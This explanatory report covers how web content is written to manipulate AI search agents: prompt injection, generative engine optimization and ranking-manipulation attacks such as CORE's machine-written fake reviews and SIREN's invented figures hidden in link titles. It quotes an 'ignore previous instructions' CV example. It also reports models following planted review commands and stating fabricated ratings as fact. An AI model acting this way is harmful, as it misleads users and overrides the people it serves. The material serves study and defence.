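# Web content written by AI to manipulate AI readers and search agents

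## How does a web page reach an AI reader?

A search agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads the results, and writes an answer or acts on them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all work this way. So does AI Mode, a part of Google Search that answers with generated prose and supporting links instead of a ranked list (Rijo, *Explaining AI Mode*, 2026). Researchers call this kind of search service a generative engine. Its answers draw on the open web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to influence them. Some publishers do this honestly, by writing a clearer page. Others plant fake reviews, tune their wording until a model ranks their product first, or hide commands in the page, hoping a model will follow them. Language models have lowered the cost of writing all of these pages.

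Google's AI Mode has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), the edited remarks of Google's chief executive. Agents that also spend money are newer. Meta released one, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and within six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Shopping is its most common use, and the average purchase is over $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

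### One shopping question, from query to recommendation

Suppose someone asks a search agent which air purifier to buy for a small flat with a cat. The agent's language model could answer from its training, but products and prices change, so it will probably search. The model writes its own queries, which may not resemble what the user typed. It might search for purifiers that handle pet hair, then noise levels in small rooms, then a comparison of two brands. Google calls this query fan-out. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, has explained that the system breaks one complex question into several parallel sub-queries, fetches results for each and combines them into one written answer.

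A search service returns a ranked list of results for each query. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test version of this process and ran 13 models through it. Each query returned at most ten results, each with an address, a title, a snippet and, where available, the text of the page. A snippet is the short summary under the title in a list of search results. The page's owner has some control over it, because search engines can take it from a description in the page's code. Commercial products return much the same fields. In an example from Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, a model is asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. It decides to search, writes a query, and receives a page's address, title, content and age.

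Next, software has to extract the readable text from the page's code, which is full of menus, scripts and styling. This often fails. About 30% of the ordinary results that Chen and colleagues stored contained only the snippet, because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. For those purifier pages, the model would have only a sentence or two to read.

Extraction can also give the model content that human visitors don't see. A browser may not display text that the extraction software keeps, and some publishers serve machines a separate version of the page. Time magazine does this openly. The machine version of Chow's *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (2026) begins with a long FAQ about the Project Management Institute, labelled as sponsored, which includes the question of whether the institute's certification is worth having.

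The agent's software then puts the pages and the user's question together. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, a study of fake products in AI shopping advice, write this step down formally. A search engine *S* takes the question *q* and returns the top *K* pages from the web *W*:

*E* = *S*(*q*; *W*) = {*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ}

The software joins this bundle of evidence to the question in a single input, *x* = [*E*; *q*], and the model generates its recommendation *y* from *x*. A manipulator who publishes fake pages changes only *W*. The search and the model work as usual, but *E* may now contain those pages.

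Real agents often repeat this loop. After each batch of results, the model either issues more queries or answers. Some products also filter the material before it enters the model's input. In recent versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write and run code to filter search results this way. The user then gets a few paragraphs that recommend, say, three purifiers, with links. An agent like Muse can also place the order.

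### No boundary between instructions and reading matter

The model's input combines standing instructions from the company that built the agent, the user's question, and web pages whose authors neither the company nor the user knows. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

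Language models have no equivalent of the standard defence against SQL injection, argues David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Security specialists had first taken prompt injection for a version of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, such as a login box, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text before it, whatever the source of that text.

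David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software tells a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, then pastes in the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as material to assess, but the model receives the hidden line in the same stream of text as the recruiter's request and may act on it. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction placed in content so that a model reading it follows the content's author instead of its user.

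Developers do try to separate their instructions from outside text. They wrap the outside text in tags and train models to prioritize the developers' instructions over anything in it that looks like an instruction. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but he regards them as an overlay on a technology that doesn't inherently make this distinction, and he doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely. The article's main advice is to restrict what a system can do once it has read text from strangers.

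How well models resist planted instructions depends a great deal on the setting. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment by Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin, who put instructions into 100 academic papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them. Instructions to review favourably worked more than 98% of the time on both systems. Chen and colleagues hid instructions in the text of one search result among ten and asked for recommendations. The attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases, averaged over their 13 models. The models and tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that resistance to planted instructions is a trained habit, strong in some uses and nearly absent in others.

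A perfect boundary would also leave much of the problem unsolved. A fake review of an air purifier, for example, contains no instruction, and it is the sort of material a shopping agent is supposed to read and use.

### Four points where an outsider can intervene

The manipulator considered here is an outsider who can publish web pages but has no other access. Chen and colleagues specify that the outsider cannot change the search engine's ranking rules or index, does not control trusted sites such as Wikipedia or government domains, and cannot see the agent's standing instructions, memory, tools or internal reasoning. Luo and Chen add that the outsider does not know which model will read the page. Many people have this much access. The outsider does not even need to own a website, because a forum's reputation can lift a post high in search results.

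Along the path of the purifier question, such a person has four chances to affect the outcome: retrieval, preference, belief and obedience.

Retrieval is the step in which the search system selects the pages a model will see. A page that no search returns has no effect, so the manipulator writes for the user's probable question and the follow-up queries an agent is likely to make. Fan-out gives the manipulator more queries to write for than a single search phrase would. Work on this step falls under generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of changing or publishing web content so that generative engines cite or recommend it. The term covers both honest and deceptive methods. For example, a manufacturer that publishes accurate noise measurements because agents look for them is doing GEO.

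Once ten purifier pages are in the input, the model selects perhaps three for its answer. A seller can make the model rank a product higher by altering the text about it, without changing the product. Researchers call this ranking manipulation, and the altered text need not look persuasive to a person.

The manipulator might invent a laboratory test or a dozen satisfied cat owners. Saying that a model "believes" this evidence is shorthand for saying that it repeats the evidence as fact or bases a recommendation on it.

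The lack of a boundary between page content and instructions causes harm when the model obeys a command in the page, such as one to name a particular brand as the best. The potential harm grows with what the agent can do. A model that can only write will produce a bad recommendation, while one with a payment method could buy the wrong thing.

One page can succeed at some of these points and fail at others. Chen and colleagues note that a search may return a manipulated page that has no visible effect on the answer, and a model may reject a planted instruction but still repeat a fabricated claim to the user. Defenses built for one point therefore do not work well at others. Software that scans pages for commands will miss a fake review. Luo and Chen stress that the output gives no warning either, because a user who asks for a recommendation gets one in the normal form even when the product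 does not exist.

Attacks of this kind work only if the AI retrieves the manipulative page, and experimenters usually assume that it does. Chen and colleagues replaced the top result, or the top three, with their own pages. Luo and Chen swapped a fake brand into real search results. Both designs isolate the model's part in the failure and avoid exposing real users to false claims on the live web. But the resulting success rates measure how often a model is fooled by a page it has already been given, which is higher than the rate a manipulator starting from an unknown website could expect.

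### How this differs from poisoning a model or a document store

Two other attacks also plant text for a model to absorb. In training-data poisoning, the attacker slips examples into the data a model learns from. The damage is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so every copy of the model has it. Luo and Chen class this as an attack that needs write access at training time. The planted examples often contain a trigger pattern that a defender can look for.

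A private document store is a closer parallel to the web. Many companies connect a model to their own files, so that it retrieves relevant passages before it answers. Chen and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, in which adding a few passages to such a store made a model give false answers chosen by the attacker. After retrieval, the attack works the same way as on the web. But a private store has an owner who decides what goes in and can inspect it, so an attacker has to get past that owner first. No single owner controls what goes on the open web, though an attacker's page must compete with every other page for a place in the results.

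A web attack can also take effect quickly, without waiting for the next round of training. Luo and Chen recount that in March 2026 China Central Television showed commercial operators posting fake reviews online and getting an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours. The effect lasts only while searches keep returning the pages. An outsider's pages also work on any agent that retrieves them, whichever company built it.

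### From search spam to written answers

People have been deceiving search engines for about as long as search engines have existed. Early engines gave great weight to the words on a page, so site owners repeated popular search terms, which is called keyword stuffing. When Google began to count links from other sites as a sign of quality, spammers built link farms, networks of sites that existed mainly to link to one another and to paying customers. Others hid keywords from visitors by setting them in white type on a white background, which search engines could still read. Search Engine Journal dates this trick to about 25 years ago. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* also mentions cloaking, which means showing the search engine one page and human visitors another. Search companies responded with penalties and better ranking methods, and spammers found new tricks.

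All of these tricks moved a page higher in a list of results. Someone searching for an air purifier still saw ten titles and addresses, opened a few, and could notice that one site was covered in advertisements or mentioned only one brand. A search agent inspects the pages for the user and reports a conclusion. The user doesn't see the clumsy layout or the odd address, and the site's claim reads like everything else in the answer. Users can still check the links. But according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, a Pew study found that people clicked on ordinary search results less often when an AI summary appeared, though it did not establish that the summary was the cause.

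## Does generative engine optimization work?

If people read AI answers and skip the links, website owners will want their pages to appear in the answers. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named this aim generative engine optimization and reported that simple rewrites raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. Later work supports a narrower claim: rewriting can make a model use more of a page it has already received, but whether the search returns the page, and how high it ranks, usually matters more.

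### The first experiments

The team collected 10,000 questions, including real Bing and Google searches, debate topics, and essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. Their experimental engine used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, to write an answer from those five pages and cite them. The researchers then picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. They ran this comparison on 1,000 of the questions.

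Three of the rewrites added quotations, statistics or citations of outside sources. Five changed the style, making the page more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words. The last stuffed the page with keywords from the query.

In a ranked list a page has a position, but in a written answer it may supply one clause or most of the text. The team's main measure, the position-adjusted word count, therefore credits a page with the words in the sentences that cite it, and gives more credit for sentences near the top:

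*V*(*c*, *r*) = [ Σ |*s*| · *e*^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) over all *s* in *S*(*c*) ] ÷ [ Σ |*s*| over all *s* in *S*(*r*) ]

*V* is the visibility of the cited page *c* in the answer *r*. *S*(*c*) is the set of sentences that cite the page, and *S*(*r*) is the set of all sentences in the answer. |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is its position from the top, and *n* is the number of sentences in the answer. Σ means the sum of the terms. The factor *e*^(−pos(*s*)/*n*), where *e* is about 2.718, shrinks from the first sentence to the last, much as clicks fall off down a page of search results. Pages cited in the same sentence share its words equally. The researchers scaled the scores so that those for all the pages in one answer add up to 1.

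For example, suppose an answer about air purifiers has three sentences of 20 words each. The first two cite a magazine's test (page A), and the third cites a manufacturer's product page (page B). The position factors for the three sentences are 0.717, 0.513 and 0.368. Page A scores (20 × 0.717 + 20 × 0.513) ÷ 60 = 0.410, and page B scores (20 × 0.368) ÷ 60 = 0.123. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores are 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B.

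The manufacturer now adds a quotation from an engineer about noise, and the model writes a new answer. The first sentence still has 20 words and cites A. The second has 25 words and cites B, and the third has 15 words and cites both. A scores (20 × 0.717 + 7.5 × 0.368) ÷ 60 = 0.285, and B scores (25 × 0.513 + 7.5 × 0.368) ÷ 60 = 0.260. After scaling, A has 0.52 and B has 0.48, so B's visibility slightly more than doubled. But the answer still cites B second, and the calculation doesn't measure whether the answer recommends B's purifier.

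Aggarwal and colleagues found these average scores, given here as percentages. Five pages shared each answer, so an average page would score about 20.

| Rewrite | Visibility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | +28% |
| Add citations | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
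| Sound authoritative | 21.3 | +10% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

The team repeated part of the test on Perplexity, a commercial generative engine, where quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1 and keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9. They published no confidence intervals for any of these figures, an omission that *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) treats as serious. In that study's measurements of OpenAI's search product, the intervals around a website's share of citations were commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide. Citation share is a different measure from the team's score, and averaging over 1,000 questions removes much of the noise, so the missing intervals matter most for the smaller gains in the table.

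### Systems that learn what to write

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoGEO, which derives its rules from an engine's answers rather than from informed guesses, as the nine rewrites were. For each of thousands of questions, the engine writes an answer from five pages, and the software selects the two pages whose visibility in the answer differs most. A language model explains why one page did better and condenses the explanation into a short insight. The system then merges these insights in batches into candidate rules and discards any that are vague or spurious. One of the remaining rules is to cover a topic comprehensively. Another, specific to shopping questions, is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

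AutoGEO rewrites a page by giving the page and the rules to a powerful model. Another version, which costs less than 1% as much to run, uses a small model. During training, the small model produces several rewrites of each page and learns from a score for each rewrite. The score combines the rewrite's gain in visibility, the share of rules it follows, and how well it keeps the original meaning.

On research questions, with a Gemini model as the engine, AutoGEO raised visibility from 20.2 to 43.8, compared with 27.8 for the best of the 2023 rewrites. AutoGEO's gain was smaller with a Claude model, from 20.2 to 30.5. The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%, but the rules for shopping questions overlapped with those for general questions by only 35% to 40%. A seller could therefore reuse more of the same advice across engines than across subjects.

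*AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that fixed strategies fail to improve nearly half of pages. The system keeps an archive of rewriting strategies, each one a prompt that sets a goal, constraints, reasoning steps, a format and a tone. One model creates variations on these prompts. A small second model, the critic, predicts how much each variation would help a given page, and only the most promising ones, plus a few random picks, go to the real engine for scoring. The system compares new strategies mainly with similar ones when deciding which to keep, which stops one successful style from taking over the archive. When a page needs rewriting, the critic picks a strategy, another model applies it, and the process repeats up to three times.

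AgenticGEO raised visibility from 20.2 to 25.5 when the engine was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. AutoGEO reached 23.7. AgenticGEO needed only about 700 scored trials to get 98% of its best result, which would matter to an outsider who has to pay a commercial engine for every query.

AutoGEO's gain in that test was much smaller than in its designers' own, where Wu and colleagues measured a rise from 19.4 to 34.9 on the 2023 questions with Gemini. In *Think Before Writing* (2026), which used GPT-4o mini as the engine, AutoGEO's rewrites scored 12.1%, lower than the untouched pages at 13.3%. That study introduced a third system, FeatGEO, which scored 18.3%. Each of the three teams found its own system best, so the size of any one gain is weak evidence of what a website owner could expect.

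### Rewriting against search position

These tests also give the model a fixed set of pages. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), this is the standard protocol in the field, and it leaves out the competition among pages to be retrieved. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) also used fixed sets, but it compared rewriting a page with moving it higher in the model's input, as a better search ranking would. It used more than 1,900 questions about retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general web topics, and measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the change.

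Of 54 combinations of rewrite and subject, only three, all in product recommendation, produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini. The best rewrite put a summary written for language models at the top of the page, which moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. Moving the original page to the front of the model's input moved them up by 2.77 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite produced a significant gain, and most pushed product pages down. Both models were small by 2025 standards, and larger ones may respond differently.

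Individual effects can be large even when the average is near zero. Adding the summary left 61% of retail products in the same position, raised 26% and lowered 13%, so a seller who tries it might benefit but can't count on it.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 results mainly to the choice of measure. A model can write more about a page without citing it earlier, as happened to page B in the purifier example. They also argue that the founding paper's position-adjusted scores agree with their own results. This is less convincing, because those scores still rise from 19.3 to 27.2 when a page gains quotations. The two studies probably measured different effects. A publisher that wants its explanation in the answer might care about the share of words, while a seller would rather be listed first.

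*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found rewriting more useful to sellers than Puerto and colleagues had. The team had models rank lists, mostly of products, shuffled each list into ten orders, and took the median position. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a rewrite combining all the styles moved 22% of items to first place. With GPT-4o mini, the average gain was equivalent to about 0.7 places in a list of ten. Small details of the test had a large effect. The team scored one set of texts, written to attack a ranking directly, with two evaluation scripts, and the average gain was 0.25 with one and 0.05 with the other, on a scale where 1 means a move from last place to first.

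The advantage shrinks as more pages use these techniques. When Puerto and colleagues increased the share of pages using a rewrite from 10% to 100%, the average gain per page shrank towards zero, because a page can move up only if another moves down. Aggarwal and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they rewrote all five pages at once. Adding citations raised the visibility of the page that Google ranked fifth by 115% and reduced that of the top page by 30%. They saw this as a benefit for small websites, which tend to rank low.

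### What live engines cite

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested common GEO advice on 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers come from a monitoring platform that Chen and Koudas operate, which sends the engines questions written for the organizations that use it. The questions were about either home internet in the United States or business software for architecture and engineering firms.

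Consultants often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions. In the home internet data, pages with such a block had 18% more citations than pages without one. But popular websites use these blocks more often, and the advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website. The apparent benefits of summary boxes, author details, faster loading and structured data (labels in a page's code that describe its content to machines) also disappeared. Pages did have more citations when their title or a paragraph closely matched the questions people asked. If a page's best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions, the page had 15.5% more citations. These are correlations, and pages on the same website can differ in ways that nobody measured.

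Chen and Koudas then sent the questions through the engines again and recorded the searches. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. For each question, it consulted an average of 26 pages and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. How often and how high a page appeared in these searches explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the measured features of the pages together explained 2.8%.

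Puerto and colleagues concluded that ordinary search optimization remains essential. Chen and Koudas's data support their emphasis on retrieval, but a good Google ranking may not help much with ChatGPT. 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the queries it wrote. ChatGPT also wrote different queries each time, so a page found in one search might not appear in the next.

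Fame also helps, even when no cited page names the brand. In the home internet data, no cited page named the brand in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT brought up one the user had not mentioned. In an experiment on the model behind ChatGPT, Chen and Koudas attached different brand names to identical product descriptions. One description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, even though the prompt stated that the names were random. They used small models through the programming interface, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

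*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even wider gap between known and unknown brands. Kumar's company, Ranqo, sells visibility tracking and GEO content, and the data cover 102 brands on its platform. When the question named no company, global brands appeared in 73% of answers, established mid-sized brands in 44% and small ones in 11%. Only 2.9% of citations went to the brand's own website, while 21% went to ranked "best of" lists, which gives sellers a reason to seek a place on other people's pages. Ranqo also uses language models to write articles on topics where a client does not appear in AI answers. Kumar leaves open whether those articles increase citations.

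*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a live experiment in which researchers invented six topics, posted between one and 20 optimized articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese web portal, and then questioned ten AI search platforms. Citations rose from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with 20, though ChatGPT and Qwen never cited the posts. Each topic had a different number of articles, so differences between the topics may explain part of the rise.

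Citation counts are also a weak measure of how much a source influences an answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), a study of 602 prompts, Perplexity cited the most sources per prompt, while ChatGPT cited fewer but drew more heavily on each. Results for the same product can vary widely with the setup. In Chen and Koudas's home internet data, 96% of Perplexity's answers had no citations.

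### Clearer writing or manipulation?

Defenders of GEO say it helps the people whose pages feed AI answers. Aggarwal and colleagues argued that generative engines take visitors away from website owners and give them little control over how their work appears, and that rewriting pages lets small publishers compete with the corporations that dominate ordinary search. Practitioners also aim for accuracy. Seer Interactive's *What Is Generative Engine Optimization (GEO) & How Does It Impact SEO?* (2024), a guide from an agency that sells this work, defines GEO as making a brand visible and accurately described in AI answers.

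Researchers who accept the practice set different limits on it. Puerto and colleagues judge it by method. They consider it ethical for owners to improve the content of their own pages, but class hidden commands and text designed to push a competitor down as "black-hat" attacks. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) makes a similar division, and adds that both camps have neglected page structure and how software extracts text from a page's code. Repairing a page that software cannot read is probably the least controversial kind of GEO.

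Wu and colleagues studied how rewriting pages for visibility affects the answers users get. They call a rewrite cooperative if the engine's answers stay as good as before, and they measured the answers' relevance, clarity and faithfulness to the sources. In their tests with Gemini, two adversarial methods raised visibility but made the answers less clear and less insightful, while AutoGEO raised it further and had neither effect. They conclude that rewriting can raise visibility without making answers worse. With Claude, however, one measure of faithfulness fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions. Vody, a company that employs one of the researchers, partly funded the work.

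Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026) argue in *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* that most GEO relies on adversarial changes that can lower quality and make consumers more sceptical. They propose rewriting text so that it ranks higher and seems less manipulative, with safeguards for factual consistency. The safeguards matter because a seller could also make text seem less manipulative by hiding its purpose better.

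Nimase and colleagues used a language model to flag product descriptions containing material meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. At a setting that flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the model flagged about 75% of those with added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those rewritten to sound authoritative. Adding quotations and adding statistics were the two most successful rewrites in the founding paper. No human judges checked the model's classifications, and a buyer might find a real statistic useful whatever the seller's motive.

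It matters whether the added statistic is real. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The example gives no source for the figure. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their examples as adding no substantial new information, but this is a new factual claim. If the rewriting model invented it, the edit would still pass Puerto and colleagues' test, because the owner changed only their own page. It could also pass much of Wu and colleagues' test, because an answer that repeats a false figure from a page is still faithful to its source.

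## How is text optimized to win a model's ranking?

To manipulate a ranking, someone picks one item, such as a particular air purifier, and searches for text that makes a model place it first. This is more targeted than following general advice, such as adding statistics to a page. Since 2024, researchers have moved from strings of nonsense characters to fluent product reviews. Their reported success rates range from almost zero to more than 80%, and much of that variation comes from how each team set up its test.

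### The ranking objective

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, write the manipulator's goal as a loss, a number to make as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation:

*L*(*q*, *I*; *T*) = −log *p*θ(*z*(*T*) | *q*, *I*)

Here *q* is the user's question and *I* is the set of items the search returned. *T* is the text about the item the manipulator wants to promote, the only thing the manipulator can change. *z*(*T*) is an output the manipulator wants, a ranked list with that item in the top *k* places. *p*θ is the probability that a model with weights θ produces such a list when given the question and the items.

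A model writes its list one token at a time, so the probability of a whole list is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to compute with, and the minus sign gives more likely lists a smaller loss. If new text raises the model's chance of listing the purifier first from 5% to 80%, the loss falls from about 3.0 to about 0.2. The formula doesn't measure whether the purifier is good, the text is true or a person could read it.

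The item's place in the search results also matters. Jin and colleagues describe its effect with a second formula:

log *P*(first) = *f*(*T*, *q*) − λ*k* + *c*

In this formula, *k* is the item's place in the search results, λ is the penalty for each place further down, *f* measures how well the text suits the question, and *c* is a constant. With λ at 0.3, an illustrative value, an average item in tenth place has about a 5% chance of coming first. Moving from first place to tenth would cut an item's chance by a factor of about 15, and better text would have to make up the difference. The formula is assumed, not measured, but it fits Puerto and colleagues' finding that moving a page to the front of the input helped more than any rewrite.

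### From nonsense strings to readable text

*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju, 2024) describes an early attack of this kind, in which software adds a string of tokens to a product's page. The software starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to estimate how a small change at each point in the string would affect the loss. It uses these estimates to pick promising token swaps, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. Researchers first used this technique to break chatbots' safety training. The resulting strings can be unreadable and still reliably raise a product's rank, according to *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

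Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack. Sellers do not have the weights of ChatGPT or Gemini, but they could tune the string on an open model, called a shadow model, and hope it also works on the closed one.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), used a second language model instead of gradients. This attacker model generates several additions to the product's text, and the software has the target model rank the products with each one. The software keeps the additions that worked best and prompts the attacker model for variations on them, so the search branches like a tree. Nimase and colleagues ran a version that used the five best additions at each level to generate the next, for up to five levels. The attack is black-box because the attacker model uses only the target's rankings. Also in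 2024, Nestaas and colleagues wrote their manipulative text by hand.

Two methods from 2025 returned to gradients but tried to produce less conspicuous text. StealthRank looks for a string that ranks well, reads fluently and avoids promotional words. RAF adds a readability term to the choice of tokens. Nimase and colleagues ran both methods and found that the constraints did not always hold. StealthRank's additions more than quadrupled the perplexity of product descriptions (a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict), and over half of the edited descriptions contained a promotional word or phrase. The sample they print is garbled and ends with a direct order to the ranking model.

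### Draft, test, revise

Jin and colleagues' method, CORE, can also work without gradients. Suppose the maker of the tenth-ranked air purifier uses it. The maker collects the question and the ten product descriptions, and writes a target ranking with its own purifier first. A language model, the generator, then drafts an argument for that ranking. Software adds the draft to the purifier's description, leaves the other nine unchanged, and asks the target model to rank all ten.

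If the purifier comes sixth, another model, the optimizer, receives the draft, the ranking it produced and the ranking the maker wants. The optimizer revises the draft, and the software tests the new version. The loop stops when the two rankings are similar enough or the attempts run out. The loop took three to five rounds on average and cost a few cents per product.

The generator writes the draft in one of two styles. In the reasoning style, it compares the products step by step and concludes in favour of the target product. In the review style, it writes as if it had bought the product and tried the alternatives. One published example praises an air fryer after "6 months of testing", compares it with rival brands and mentions a picky teenager who liked the results. A language model wrote the whole review, and nobody had tested the air fryer. The loss function rewards such a review as long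 as it raises the product's rank.

To test CORE, Jin and colleagues used Amazon's search results to build ProductBench, a collection of 200 products in each of 15 categories. For every product, they searched Amazon, saved the top ten results and tried to promote the item in last place. The ranking models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. With the most effective style of text, CORE moved the last item to first place in 80.3% of trials on average, into the top three in 86.6% and into the top five in 91.4%.

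They also compared it with the earlier methods on home and kitchen products. The table gives the share of trials in which the promoted product came first, for three of the four models.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's token search | 32.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' tree search | 34.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| StealthRank | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.5% |
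| RAF | 44.0% | 48.5% | 41.0% |
| CORE, token string | 33.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| CORE, reasoning | 81.0% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| CORE, review | 79.0% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

The comparison favours CORE's two written styles because CORE's loop could test each draft on the target model. The older methods had to prepare their text on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and then use it on the models in the table. CORE's own token string, which also came from the small model, did no better than the search from 2024.

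Direct feedback explains only part of the gap. When Jin and colleagues gave reviews tuned on GPT-4o unchanged to the other three models, the product still came first in 58% to 68% of trials. Fluent text from a capable model seems to work on many models, although tuning the reviews on the model that would rank the products added 15 to 21 percentage points.

### How much the 80% figure shows

The promoted product always starts in last place and the original order serves as the baseline, so the baseline success rate is 0%, which makes the improvement look as large as possible. Jin and colleagues report that the models mostly kept to the order of the search results. But the tenth result on Amazon may be nearly as good as the third, and a model that judged the products on their merits might have moved some of these items up anyway. The experiment also lacks a control in which the same product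 gains a few paragraphs of true information. Some of the effect could come from that product having a longer description than the other nine.

The experiment gave the ranking models their ten products as structured data and told them to use nothing else. Like most experiments of this kind, it left out retrieval, whereas a real search agent might also have read independent tests. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and the other three models from 2025, so all four are old by late 2026 standards.

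The method also works outside shopping. Jin and colleagues repeated the test with passages of text for 200 general search questions and with travel itineraries for 200 questions about what to see in various cities. Reviews and arguments moved the last item to first place in roughly 70% to 80% of these trials, though the model was again ranking a fixed list of ten each time.

### Nine rounds on a tour operator's website

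*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what one page can do, because it used real web pages and a newer model. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for the best restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in particular cities and saved the full text of the pages that the models' searches returned. They then edited one saved copy and gave the whole set back to the model in the original order, so any consistent change in the ranking had to come from the edit.

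In one run, the manipulator was a small wildlife tour operator editing its own site. The same model, Sonnet 5, wrote the edits, answered a tourist's question and reported the operator's rank. The edits went into link titles and image descriptions, which most visitors would not notice. Before any editing, the answer listed three rivals, with their review counts and star ratings, and left the operator out.

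The first edits praised the operator in general terms and earned it an honourable mention below the list, but it dropped out of the answer several times over the next few rounds. In round seven, the attacker noticed that the model was ranking rivals by specific figures from review sites, so it invented similar figures for the operator, and the operator rose to second place. In round eight, the attacker repeated the claim across many more links, and the operator disappeared again. The attacker took this as a penalty for spam and went back to a few well-placed claims, and the operator came first in round nine.

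The wording of the answer changed with the rank. When the operator ranked second, the model attributed the invented figures to the business and wrote that it "markets itself as" top-rated. When the operator ranked first, the model presented the figures as fact.

Caville and colleagues ran 124 such trials, each using one of 23 editing techniques for up to 20 rounds, and the chosen business reached first place in 62. The trials cover only four questions, each asked of two models, so they are not 124 independent pieces of evidence. In 32 trials, the team used only techniques that had already done well on other questions. The other 92 trials covered every technique, and their success rate was 61% for Haiku and 26% for Sonnet.

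Chance is unlikely to explain the edits' success. When the team replayed the unedited pages 160 times, the chosen business never came first. They then tested each of the 62 winning edits in ten new sessions, and the business came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. An edit that wins once with Sonnet may fail with the next user.

Repeated attempts made the attack more likely to succeed. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded in the first round, and in the full set of techniques, none did against Sonnet. This does not prove that the attacker learned from its failures, because 20 unrelated attempts would also be more likely to produce a success than one. Caville and colleagues did not compare the attacker with a series of unrelated attempts.

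### Claims against commands

Some edits added claims about the business, while others added commands to the model. Caville and colleagues scored the best rank reached in each trial on a scale from 0, for no movement, to 1, for a rise from last place to first. In a page's visible text, claims averaged 0.96 and commands averaged 0.21, or 0.04 against Sonnet. Sonnet sometimes recognized a command as planted and told the user which page contained it. It did not consistently object to an invented ranking or a made-up FAQ entry.

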